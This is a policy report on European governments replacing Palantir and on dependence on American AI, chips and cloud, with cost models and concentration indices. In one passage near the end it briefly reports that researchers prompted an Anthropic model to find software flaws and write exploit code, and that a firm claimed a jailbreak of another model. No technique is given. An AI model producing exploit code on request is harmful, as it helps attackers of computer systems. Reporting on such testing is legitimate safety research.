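Microsoft and Amazon have since lowered one of these costs. They told the CMA that they would waive egress fees for British customers who switch provider, for at least 180 days, and build direct connections between their data centres. In *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), the CMA welcomed the changes but left open whether they would give customers more choice. It planned to review progress after six months. Customers who switch still have to adapt their programs and retrain their staff.

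### What European law now requires

The EU's Data Act, published on EUR-Lex, gives customers of cloud and similar services a legal right to switch providers. A provider cannot demand more than two months' notice, and it then has 30 days to complete the switch. If that is technically unfeasible, the provider must explain why within 14 working days and may take up to seven months. It must keep the service running in the meantime and support the customer's exit strategy. After the switch, the customer has at least 30 days to retrieve data.

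Since January 2024, cloud providers may charge customers no more than their direct costs for a switch, and from 12 January 2027 they may not charge for switching at all, according to A-Team Insight. They may still charge customers who use two clouds at the same time for the cost of moving data between them. The rules also apply to American companies that serve European customers, according to Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Why cloud service providers should review their contracts*.

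The Data Act is less useful for leaving a platform like Palantir's. It covers cloud services, so it probably does not help an agency that runs the software on its own servers. EU law also leaves national security to the member states. Providers may withhold data about the internal workings of their service to protect trade secrets, and an agency and its supplier could disagree about whether the links between records count as such data.

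Even where the rules apply in full, the provider's part of the switch should take no more than nine months, including notice. The Dutch plan takes at least two years, so the provider is not the main cause of delay.

EU governments may also weaken the rules. A draft from June 2026 would exempt custom-made services from most of the switching duties if the customer signed the contract by 12 September 2025. It would let providers include proportionate penalties for leaving a fixed-term contract early. Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026) reports that two committees of the European Parliament want to remove the exemption, because providers could relabel standard products as custom-made. A platform that the supplier has largely adapted to one agency might qualify for the exemption without relabelling.

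The amendments are not yet law. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that member states had agreed on their position. They must now negotiate with the Parliament, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Industry groups did not expect the Parliament to settle its position before early 2027.

### When leaving is worth the cost

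A ten-year example with invented figures shows how switching costs and the fear of a cut-off combine. Suppose that leaving a platform costs a government €60 million once, plus €4 million a year because the replacement is not as good. If the government stays and loses access, the damage is €400 million. Let p be the chance of a cut-off in any year. Over ten years, the expected costs in millions of euros are

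Stay: 10 × p × 400 = 4,000p

Leave: 60 + 10 × 4 = 100

Leaving is cheaper if p is above 100 / 4,000, or 2.5%. If governments that left earlier have solved enough problems to halve the one-off cost, leaving costs 70 instead of 100, and the threshold falls to 1.75%.

The one-off cost accounts for 1.5 percentage points of the original threshold, and lost performance accounts for the other 1. Help with the move reduces only the one-off cost, so the threshold cannot fall below 1% unless the replacement itself improves.

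A slow exit raises the threshold, because the government pays for the move but remains exposed until it is finished. If the move takes T years and the new system's poorer performance costs nothing until then, the threshold is

p = 60 / [400 × (10 − T)] + 4 / 400

With a two-year move it is about 2.9%, and with a five-year move it is 4%.

The example also shows why a government might let others go first. Suppose a government can wait two years and then leave at half the one-off cost. The move then adds 30 to its total, eight years of lower performance add 32, and two years of exposure to a cut-off add 800p, which makes 62 + 800p.

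| Yearly chance of a cut-off | Stay for ten years | Leave now | Leave after two years at half the one-off cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 | 100 | 70 |
| 3% | 120 | 100 | 86 |
| 6% | 240 | 100 | 110 |

Waiting is the cheapest choice when p is between about 1.9% and 4.75%. From 2.5%, leaving now is cheaper than never leaving, but waiting is cheaper than both. If every government reasons this way, none leaves first and the one-off cost never falls. Early movers must either fear a cut-off more than the rest or have other reasons to leave, such as a domestic supplier that wants the contract.

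These thresholds are more precise than anyone's knowledge of p. No European government has lost Palantir's software in this way, so officials have no past cases to base an estimate on. One well-informed adviser could reasonably put p at 1% and recommend staying, while another could reasonably put it at 5% and recommend leaving at once. The €400 million figure is just as uncertain, since the damage would depend on whether the cut-off came in peacetime or during a war.

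The calculation also allows for more than one cut-off in ten years. If a cut-off could happen only once, the original threshold would be about 2.8% instead of 2.5%.

### The Dutch two-track plan

The Dutch defence ministry plans to reduce its risks by developing a European system for military decisions. It will keep Palantir's software running until that system works.

In mid-2026 the ministry was still designing the basic parts of the new system and judging how mature the European products were. It plans to set up a special unit later to install the system, test it and bring it into service. Boswijk had already spoken to his German and French counterparts, and officials were discussing a joint development programme with those two countries, Britain and Norway. A joint programme would share the development costs, but the ministry would also have to wait for other governments to agree.

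Funding is only partly settled. Defensie's internal note accompanying the draft letter states that the 2026 defence white paper includes the investment. Six days later, Boswijk told parliament that the ministry was still working out how much money it needed.

Boswijk had described the Dutch use of Palantir as very limited, yet the letter calls its continued use crucial and says it gives a substantial operational advantage. Both can be true if a few units depend heavily on it. One would also expect this if the size of a system has little effect on how hard it is to leave, as with the mainframes.

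The ministry has introduced three safeguards for the interim:

- Only Palantir employees who have Dutch nationality and have passed security screening may enter the network.
- All data stay under Dutch control in the ministry's own private cloud, and none go to a data centre abroad.
- Palantir's staff take no part in operations or exercises, and can see only metadata, such as catalogues of the data and statistics on their use.

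The letter followed a question from MP Michelle Jagtenberg about a news report that Palantir could access secret defence data. The safeguards address that concern well if the ministry enforces them. They also partly address Daum's objection to industry staff, who may enter the Dutch network but may not see the data.

The safeguards would do little to protect the ministry if its access were cut off, because it still depends on Palantir for updates and the licence. The Netherlands will face that risk until at least mid-2028.

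The transition could take much longer, because the plan sets no date for removing the last Palantir software. The phase-out begins only once the European system's core is ready, so any delay to the new system extends the use of the old one. This protects the armed forces from losing a tool they need, but it also leaves nobody obliged to finish. MPs tried to add a deadline in October by asking for a timeline of at most two years.

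The ministry's plan lists open standards among its principles, which should make the next exit easier. A later government may be able to replace part of the European system without converting everything again.

### When governments go back

Sarkar notes that Munich, Vienna and the police and tax administration of Lower Saxony all switched to open-source software and then returned to their old suppliers. Munich spent about a decade moving its staff to Linux before its council voted in 2017 to go back to Windows. Sarkar's table of 22 switches omits all three cases, so it gives too favourable an impression of how such moves turn out.

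Sarkar links the failures to weaknesses of open-source development, which often lacks central organisation and steady funding and relies on volunteers. This may be one reason governments now pay companies to build alternatives. A contract with ChapsVision should avoid some of these problems, since one company is responsible for the product, but users could still reject the software and a new government could still change its mind.

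The risk of reversal makes leaving less attractive. In the ten-year example, suppose the replacement has a one-in-five chance of failing after three years, and returning costs another €60 million. If it fails, the government pays for two moves and is exposed to a cut-off again for the remaining seven years. This risk raises the threshold for leaving from 2.5% to about 3.1%.

A government can move in stages, which leaves an agency with less to undo if the first stage fails. The French Gendarmerie had switched its office programs by 2005 and began work on its own operating system three years later. Stages are harder to arrange for a platform whose main purpose is to join all the databases, although an agency could start with a single investigation unit.

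### What AI-written software changes

AI can now do some of the work that makes leaving slow. In March 2026 the CMA expected coding agents (AI systems that write and test software with little supervision) to reduce the engineering effort of switching clouds "at least to a degree". It also reported that cloud companies were introducing agents to help customers move programs from their own servers to the cloud, and expected these agents to later help customers switch between clouds. Coding agents have become considerably more capable since then.

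AI agents should help most with data conversion and rebuilt workflows, because their work can be checked against the old system. An agency can run thousands of past searches on both systems and have an agent correct the new one until the results match. When the results differ because the old software was wrong, an analyst still has to decide what to do.

AI can also narrow the performance gap between Palantir and its European competitors. A small European company can add missing features faster if AI agents write most of the code, and a ministry could build some tools itself. But Palantir can use the same agents to improve its own product, so the gap may not close.

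Coding agents hardly change the other obstacles to leaving. An agent cannot end a contract early or take responsibility for approving a system that will hold secret data. Accreditation could even take longer if agents produce more code than the specialists can inspect. Analysts still need time to learn and trust the new system, and a general may want to see it work in an exercise before using it in a war. An ally that shares data through Palantir will also still be using Palantir.

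Secrecy is a further obstacle. To convert a classified database, the agent needs to see how it is organised and probably some of the records. An intelligence agency that is leaving an American supplier will not want to send this information to a model on an American company's servers. It could run an open-weight model on its own machines, but the agent would be somewhat weaker.

In the ten-year example, suppose data conversion and rebuilt workflows make up half of the one-off cost, and AI does both at no cost. The threshold for leaving falls to 1.75%, as it does when earlier movers halve the cost. If AI also helps the European supplier reduce the yearly performance loss from €4 million to €1 million, the threshold falls to 1%.

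Agents may reduce the cost of building a replacement more than the time it takes to switch. If they finished the Dutch system's software a year early, the ministry would still have to test and accredit it and train its users before the first unit could stop using Palantir.

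## Whether exits reduce dependence on a few frontier AI suppliers

Palantir does not develop frontier models, the most capable AI models available at a given time, so a government that replaces Palantir's software may rely as much as before on the few companies that do. Supporters of the exits still expect them to reduce dependence, because each contract funds another supplier and gives later buyers one more option. Sceptics reply that the new supplier will probably use the same American chips, cloud services or models, so the dependence moves to a part of the system that ministers and journalists seldom examine.

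### Measuring concentration layer by layer

Each side could be right about a different layer. Competition authorities measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, named after the economists Orris Herfindahl and Albert Hirschman. It is the sum of the squares of all the suppliers' market shares, in percent:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding up the squares of suppliers' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a market split evenly among n suppliers scores 10,000 / n. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

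The table counts shares by the supplier's home country. If ten governments of equal size all use one American data-analysis platform, the platform layer scores 10,000. If five of them move to a French rival, the score falls to 50² + 50², or 5,000. But if both platforms run on American models and chips, those layers stay at 10,000.

| What the ten governments do | Platform | Model | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
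| All stay with the American platform | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Five move to a French platform with American models | 5,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Five move to a French platform with French models | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Five each move to a platform from their own country, with American models | 3,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| All move to a French platform with French models | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

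The last row has the same scores as the first because the supplier's identity does not affect the index. A European government may have good reasons to prefer a French monopoly to an American one, but it would still depend on a single supplier.

The result also depends on how much each government uses the platform. If the five that leave account for only 10% of the spending, the index for the platform layer falls to 90² + 10², or 8,200. Exits like the Dutch one, from a system the defence ministry calls small, would hardly change an index based on spending.

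A lower score does not mean that any single government has become safer, because each of the ten still uses one platform for the task. Suppose each supplier has a 2% chance of going bankrupt in a given year. Whether the ten governments share one supplier or are split between two, an average of 0.2 governments a year will lose theirs. Splitting them does reduce the chance that all ten lose their supplier in the same year, from 2% to 0.04%, if the two companies fail independently. If both depend on the same model developer, its failure could stop both platforms at once.

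### How concentrated the lower layers are

Chip manufacturing is the most concentrated layer. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. Nvidia's chips provide more than 60% of the world's AI computing power, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest.

The United States hosted about three-quarters of the world's AI computing cluster performance in May 2025, and China hosted 15%, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation. These figures are based on location, so an American company's data centre in Frankfurt counts as German. Epoch AI also found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* estimates China's current share at about 11%, measured by electrical power, and projects that Europe will have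 about 5% in 2031.

The CMA found that Microsoft and Amazon lead the European cloud market. For France, Chatelain (2026), in *Synthèse rapport commission d'enquête numérique*, reports the revenue of five cloud companies, using figures from a National Assembly inquiry that ran from February to July 2026: €1,205 million for Amazon, €880 million for OVH, €803 million for Google, €160 million for Scaleway and €142 million for Outscale. OVH, Scaleway and Outscale are French. Among these five, the concentration index is about 2,900 by company and 5,300 by home country. The true American share is higher because the comparison leaves out Microsoft.

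The leading models are American. In November 2026 the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Google's new model third, behind one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*). In a chart by Poleg, based on Epoch AI's database of notable models, the United States and China account for nearly all the computing power used to train frontier models.

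| Layer | Shares counted by | Approximate index |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture of leading AI chips | Company | Close to 10,000 |
| Chip design | Company | Above 3,600 |
| AI computing power, May 2025 | Country where it is located | 5,900 |
| Cloud revenue in France, five companies | Company | 2,900 |
| Cloud revenue in France, five companies | Home country | 5,300 |
| Three top-ranked models, November 2026 | Home country | 10,000 |

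Every layer in the table is highly concentrated by the American standard. Replacing Palantir does not directly change any of these figures, but it could do so indirectly if the new platform uses different models or a different cloud.

### What the European replacements run on

ChapsVision has published little about which suppliers ArgonOS relies on. When France chose the software, ChapsVision (2026) announced that ArgonOS could run on any infrastructure, including a customer's own servers, and that all the company's shareholders were European. The product page, *ArgonOS Data & AI Platform for critical business decisions*, adds that the software can run on machines with no outside connection. Users can ask it questions in ordinary language and have it write reports, which requires a language model. But neither the announcement nor the product page names a model developer, cloud company or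 chip maker.

ChapsVision owns some of the AI in ArgonOS. En-Contact reports that the platform draws on companies ChapsVision has bought, including Systran, which makes translation software, and Deveryware, which analyses locations and other digital traces. The French intelligence agency may not need a commercial cloud, because its parent ministry has run its own since 2017.

ChapsVision discloses more about the suppliers for another of its products, Sinequa, which searches companies' documents and runs AI agents on them. Sinequa works with any language model, has a version built for Microsoft's Azure cloud, and can connect Claude, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini to a customer's data. ChapsVision is evidently willing to support American models, but this does not show that ArgonOS uses one at an intelligence agency. If ArgonOS gives customers the same choice, a spy agency could run a French model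 on its own servers while a bank used an American model on an American cloud. Both would appear as customers of a European platform, but the bank would depend much more on American companies.

French civil servants are getting an assistant based on Mistral's models, which reduces dependence on foreign models but not on foreign chips. NVIDIA reports that Mistral's first large installation in France runs on 18,000 NVIDIA GB200 systems. Mistral's technology chief, Timothée Lacroix, said when asked about European alternatives to such chips, "Today, there is no equivalent in Europe" (Gerut, 2026, *Getting control where we can*). Mistral's models are also available through Microsoft, Amazon and Google, according to Mistral AI's *Deployment*, so a ministry can choose a French model and still run it on an American cloud.

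The French company Cloud Temple runs a cloud with SecNumCloud certification, which the French government requires for commercial clouds that host particularly sensitive data. It offers 45 open models, and of the seven model families it names, only Mistral's is European. The others include Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and the Chinese families Qwen and DeepSeek. Cloud Temple also rents out Nvidia chips. A ministry that uses this service has a French host, but it may use a Chinese model and will probably use American chips.

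Older government systems also depend on foreign suppliers. According to the Assemblée nationale, France's public finance directorate told the parliamentary inquiry in May that its main dependence outside Europe was on IBM and Oracle hardware, made almost entirely in Asia and the United States.

### Whether the dependence has moved

These examples support the sceptics' description of the lower layers, but not their claim that exits move dependence there. Palantir's software also needs chips and can use American language models. If its replacement does the same, the government depends on suppliers at those layers as much as before, but no longer depends on Palantir for its platform.

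An exit shifts dependence to the layers beneath the platform, such as models and cloud services, only if the new system uses more foreign technology in those layers than the old one did. Suppose an agency ran Palantir on its own servers without a language model. If it switched to a European product that sent every question to a model in an American cloud, it would gain a European supplier but depend on an American company in a new way. This is a real risk because agencies are choosing replacements while they also want to add AI agents.

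A government would have more time to react to losing its chip supplier than to losing a hosted model, even if both layers score 10,000. Chips that an agency has already bought keep working if the manufacturer stops selling to it, but a model hosted by its developer stops working as soon as the developer ends the service.

France shows that one prominent exit can change little across a whole state. Chatelain found that models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and Microsoft's Copilot, were widespread in several ministries, social security funds, the Paris public hospitals and the national employment agency. Non-European suppliers received 59% of the recorded state spending on AI software and services. Official contracts understate the dependence, since 55% of the 1,867 public employees in a survey admitted to using chatbots informally.

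The spending records are incomplete. They cover €2.3 billion of digital spending, while witnesses cited €4.2 billion. Chatelain's Green parliamentary group requested the inquiry and wants France to rely less on American companies, but most of the findings on software use come from the administrations' own answers.

There is also evidence that exits reduce dependence. In 2025, suppliers with SecNumCloud certification received almost half of the central administration's orders under France's main public cloud contract. The big American cloud companies lost market share under that contract, but spending with them still rose because total orders grew from €20 million in 2022 to €84 million in 2025. When total spending is growing, a government can spread it among more suppliers and still pay the largest ones more each year.

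### Open-weight models as a way out

The most practical way to reduce dependence on model developers is to use open-weight models. An agency that runs its own copy does not reveal its questions to the developer, and the developer cannot withdraw the model. According to Mistral AI, its smaller open models run on a single Nvidia gaming graphics card, while the larger ones need four or more data-centre chips. The agency would still need foreign chips, but it could buy them in advance.

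Small models can also sometimes match much larger ones. Stanford HAI reports that the open model OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matched Grok 4, a leading commercial model of 2025, on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. Its developers did this by selecting better training data, which costs much less than building the largest data centres. But Grok 4 was no longer at the frontier by late 2026, so this does not show that small open models match today's best systems.

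The best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the American leaders. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, led open-weight models on 3 December 2026 on one index of progress. A European government that wants the strongest model it can run on its own will therefore often have to choose a Chinese one.

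On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American startups and large companies were also adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, easy to customise and worked well. Their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs called the trend a security risk, warned that removing the models later would take years, and recommended barring them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (The Record, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*). They also wanted the United States to build up its own open models.

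The chairs' description of the models' quality is credible because they want companies to stop using the models. Their warning about removal is harder to assess. A programmer can often replace the model behind a single application in a week, but a company may have customised a model for dozens of products, or bought software without knowing which model it contains. Removing the models across an economy could therefore take years.

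Governments have mostly kept the option of running open Chinese models locally. The Czech and Victorian bans on DeepSeek's products, for example, exempted open models that run locally. Running a model this way stops data from reaching China, but the developer may still have built in flaws or biases that an agency might not find through testing. An intelligence service will probably worry about this more than a tax office that wants to summarise letters.

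Nobody can take the agency's current model away, but the agency still depends on its supplier for the next one. *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (Bloomberg, 2026) reports that Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November without releasing the weights. Alibaba says the model rivals Anthropic's and OpenAI's. If other Chinese developers also withheld the weights of their best models, governments could keep using the last open versions, but those would fall further behind each month. European and American open models would remain available, so governments could keep their systems running, though with lower-quality models.

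### What a lag of some months costs

How much quality a government gives up depends on how fast the frontier is moving. The evaluator METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on its largely software tasks, with a doubling about every 3.6 months. If that pace were steady, a model L months behind would have a horizon of

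27 × 2^(−L / 3.6) hours

| Months behind | Horizon in hours | Share of the leader's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 | 100% |
| 3 | 15 | 56% |
| 6 | 8.5 | 31% |
| 12 | 2.7 | 10% |

A six-month lag would therefore reduce the length of the tasks a government's AI could complete by more than two-thirds. At the slower pace of one doubling a year, the same lag would reduce it by only about 29%.

The loss looks smaller when measured in time. A government that is always six months behind gets each new ability six months late, however fast the frontier moves. How much that delay matters depends on the task. Software that translates intercepted messages or finds a car's owner may already work well enough that a better model would add little. A cybersecurity agency facing attackers who use the newest models loses much more, because its success depends on how well it performs relative to them.

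Public administrations also adopt models slowly, so approving open models faster can make up for some of their lag. If an agency takes nine months to approve a model for secret data, an American model will be nine months old when analysts start using it. An open model that was six months behind at its release would be 15 months behind after an equally long approval. But if the agency already has approved hardware and approves new open models in three months, the open model would be nine months behind, the same as the American one.

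### Depending on an ally

If Germany's domestic intelligence agency adopts ArgonOS, it will replace possible dependence on an American company with dependence on a French one, ChapsVision. ChapsVision uses local partners to make this dependence more acceptable. It has an agreement with the German company SVA to supply ArgonOS to security authorities, which it calls a "strategic pillar of European integration". Its partner for Scandinavia is Kalmar Group. A local partner can install and maintain the software, but ChapsVision still controls its development unless the contract gives the customer the source code and the right to change it.

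ChapsVision is also much smaller than the American suppliers, with nearly 1,100 employees and about €200 million in annual revenue. It says it is profitable, but a government that relies on it for ten years has to consider that it could run into financial trouble or that its owners could sell it. All its shareholders are European today, but only a legal restriction on sales could keep its ownership European.

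France and Germany share EU law, a court that can settle disputes and many common interests. Depending on France may therefore be less dangerous for Germany than depending on the United States, even if the index scores both the same. But the German officials who objected to Arcadia as a new dependence were right about how such dependence works, because a German army that could not run or repair the system without French companies would have to rely on those companies' goodwill.

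Full independence is not necessarily the best policy, however. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, treat sovereignty as a matter of degree. In their model a government chooses how open to be to foreign technology, from O = 0 (not at all) to O = 1 (completely). Openness brings a benefit of g × ln(1 + kO), which grows more slowly as O rises, and a risk that costs pO. With α for the weight that the government gives to sovereignty and λ for its sensitivity to risk, the best choice between those limits is

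O = (1 − α) × g / (λ × p) − 1 / k

With invented values of α = 0.5, g = 1 and k = 4, a government should choose an openness of 0.75 when λ × p is 0.5. If the risk doubles, the best openness falls to 0.25, and it reaches zero only if the risk doubles again. So a worsening dispute with Washington can justify leaving some American suppliers without justifying leaving them all.

Singh and Sengupta, both of the consulting company Accenture, use a single figure for a whole country's openness. A government would do better to choose a separate figure for each layer of technology. Staying open has a very large benefit for chips, because Europe has no equivalent. For data-analysis platforms, a European supplier may provide most of the same benefit with less risk. On this reasoning, it is consistent for a government to replace Palantir while buying Nvidia chips.

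### Sovereignty as a product

Companies increasingly sell sovereignty as a product. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) examines how Nvidia, the big cloud companies and several model developers use the word. It identifies Nvidia as one of the earliest and main promoters of "sovereign AI". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says every country needs it. Buying Nvidia's chips can then count as a step towards independence, even though it makes the country more dependent on Nvidia.

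Yew and colleagues compare foreign AI suppliers with American and British oil companies in the Middle East in the twentieth century. Aramco, then an American company, described its business in Saudi Arabia as a partnership that would modernise the country. Later contracts gave oil-producing states more formal authority, but states that could not examine the companies' operations had little real control. Similarly, a government can own a data centre without having the staff to run it or check what the supplier does there. Nvidia's sovereign AI work in India has included training more than 100,000 developers, which gives the country useful skills but also makes it harder to switch to another company's chips.

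The comparison has limits, as Yew and colleagues acknowledge. Oil companies extracted a resource the host country already had, while AI companies sell it something it lacks. A country that buys chips can also use them to train its own models, and its engineers may later work for a competitor.

American cloud companies now offer sovereign clouds that keep customers' data in Europe. In 2025 France's digital minister called their European partnerships a form of "sovereignty-washing". Keeping data in Europe does not settle which country's law applies to the company. For example, according to Chatelain, the American company Salesforce, which supplies a personnel system to France's education ministry, acknowledged that foreign authorities could request access to its customers' data.

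European companies use the word "sovereign" just as freely. OUTSCALE's *Large Sovereign Language Models as a Service (LLMaaS)* advertises a "fully sovereign AI stack" with Mistral's models, although the graphics processors it runs on almost certainly come from outside Europe. Mistral AI presents a choice of open models and processing regions as part of sovereignty. ChapsVision describes ArgonOS as "sovereign by design" and promises "no lock-in". Yet ArgonOS models the customer's data as links between people, events and companies, which are among the hardest things to convert when an agency changes platforms.

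These labels can reflect real protections. A French host can protect data from some American legal demands, and a model on an agency's own server keeps working if its developer withdraws. But each protection covers only one layer, and a buyer who sees the whole product labeled "sovereign" may not check the other layers.

In *Who Can Change Course?*, Tran (2026) proposes a more demanding test: whether the government still has an alternative that is technically, contractually and organisationally feasible. The index cannot measure this, because a market can have five suppliers while each customer is locked in to one. A government could pass the test with a foreign product if it had its data in an open format, staff who understood the system and a contract that let it leave.

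The French Gendarmerie comes closer than most to independence from its suppliers, because it can keep using and changing its open-source software if a supplier disappears. It still has Microsoft Office on fewer than 2% of its workstations, mainly because the courts and other partners use tools or file formats that require it.

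## What the spread of exits does to leverage over access

A state has leverage over access if other governments rely on a company within its jurisdiction and the state can make that company stop serving them. Fear of American leverage is a recurring theme in the European debate about Palantir. Exits can weaken such leverage, but cheaper measures can too, and some exits leave most of it in place.

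### Dependence as a source of power

The economist Albert Hirschman studied this kind of power in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). Trade benefits both sides, but ending it may hurt one much more than the other. Eichengreen, in *Barry Eichengreen explains why a book published in 1945*, describes what Hirschman called the "influence effect", in which a dominant state can arrange its trade so that a disruption hurts its partners more than itself. A partner is most exposed if it gains a lot from the trade and would need a long and painful adjustment to do without it. It may then make concessions to keep the trade going, even without an open threat.

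Hirschman mostly wrote about pairs of countries. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized interdependence*, look instead at networks, such as the messaging system banks use to arrange international transfers. Network effects tend to concentrate traffic in a few hubs. A state with authority over a hub can collect the information that passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the "panopticon effect". It can also cut others off from the hub, which they call the "chokepoint effect".

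To use a hub as leverage, a state must host it and have laws and agencies that let the state give it orders. In 2019 Farrell and Newman judged that the United States and its allies could use bank messaging both to collect information and to cut other countries off. On the internet, they judged, the United States could only collect information, because it had no institutions for cutting other countries off. The first known American attempt to cut foreigners off from a particular frontier model came in June 2026, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

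### The American order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so the company offered it only to vetted organisations that defend computer systems, under a scheme called Project Glasswing.

Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic by letter that it would need a licence to supply either model to anyone outside the United States, or to any foreigner inside it. Anthropic would face penalties if it disobeyed, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The order covered even the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Because the order took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, the company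 switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

The letter cited national security but gave no details. An administration official told Axios that another company claimed to have "jailbroken" Mythos, meaning it had found a way around the model's safeguards. The official also said the government had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success.

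Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon. They had prompted Fable 5 to find software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same code. The company had an obvious interest in this result, but some officials involved also came to see the document that raised the alarm as misleading, according to New York Times reporting cited in Christakis's *The Anthropic episode*.

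The government withdrew the order in two steps. On 26 June it let about 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model, and the company and the Commerce Department confirmed the decision, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026).

| Period in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
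|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | The public, worldwide | Vetted cyber defenders |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | About 100 American organisations |
| From 1 July | The public, worldwide | American organisations, with foreign partners to follow |

In his letter, Lutnick gave as his reason for lifting the controls Anthropic's commitments to look for and report security risks, work with the government on releasing future models, and disclose malicious use. Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that the Commerce Department reserved the right to bring the licence requirement back. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Several outlets suggested that industry criticism and fear of foreign competition had also influenced the government, but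 The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* treats this as analysis, not as an official explanation.

### How other governments responded

Britain asked for an exemption from the American order, but a source told the press there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reports that American officials indicated they were more likely to relax the order for everyone than for Britain alone.

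Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the EU lost the offer days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The EU therefore had more at stake than its members' access to a public chatbot. Brussels then took the matter up with the White House. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) points out that the EU had to negotiate with the government that could switch the model off rather than the company that made it.

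French politicians from Jean-Luc Mélenchon on the left to Jordan Bardella on the far right called for more independence. Four days after the order, Prime Minister Lecornu announced the replacement of Palantir. A European Commission spokesperson said the order illustrated the need for technological sovereignty, but added that measures should not discriminate against partners.

Observers disagreed about whether this was the "kill switch" that Europeans had feared. *Dependence Day?* (2026), a note the French AI and Digital Council published three days after the order, concluded that it was. Council members also cited a 2019 case in which Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela after an American executive order. But they thought a large or lasting cut-off of ordinary services, such as office software and cloud hosting, was unlikely.

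Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, argues that the order was not aimed at Europe. Officials had reportedly first wanted Anthropic to withdraw the models from everyone. On his reading, the order singled out foreigners because export controls were the only legal tool immediately available, and they restrict what foreigners receive, not what Americans use at home. American law treated strong encryption the same way in the 1990s.

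The partial release on 26 June fits this account less well, because the government then chose which organisations could return, and all of them were American. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, did not begin testing Mythos 5 until September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

Whatever its purpose, Washington made no demands of foreign governments when it issued the order, so Britain could not have kept its access by changing a policy. The order showed that the United States can cut off a model within hours, but it did not test whether threatening to do so would win concessions from an ally.

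### What a threat is worth

The strength of such a threat depends on how much the government would lose each month and how long it would take to find a replacement. If c is the monthly loss and T is the number of months needed to replace the service, the threat is worth at most

V = c × T

Suppose, to use invented figures, that losing a service costs a government €10 million a month and replacing it takes 24 months. The government would then accept any demand that cost it less than €240 million. A tested fallback that it could bring into use within six months would lower that limit to €60 million, cutting the leverage over it by three-quarters even if it stayed with its supplier.

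| The government's position | Months to replace | Most the threat is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Has announced an exit but done no work on it | 24 | €240 million |
| Is halfway through a 24-month replacement | 12 | €120 million |
| Stays, but can buy a product that other governments have already tested | 12 | €120 million |
| Stays, with its own tested fallback | 6 | €60 million |
| Has completed its exit | 0 | Nothing |

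An exit therefore starts to reduce leverage long before it is complete, provided the work is going well. In the Dutch case, a European system that was nearly ready in early 2028 would make an American cut-off much less damaging, even if every unit still used Palantir. So a state that wants to use its leverage over a departing customer gains most by acting early.

The spread of exits matters most for governments that stay with foreign platforms. If French, German and Dutch contracts produce a battlefield system that works, Poland could adopt it in an emergency faster than it could build a replacement from nothing. Poland's dependence on Palantir would then be less dangerous, even though Poland had done nothing to reduce it. Announcements of exits would not shorten the time Poland needs to switch unless they led to a working product.

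A fallback can be worth maintaining as insurance, even if nobody ever threatens a cut-off. In the example, it reduces the damage from a cut-off by €180 million. If the chance of a cut-off is 3% a year, the fallback saves an average of €5.4 million a year, so it pays for itself if it costs less than that to maintain.

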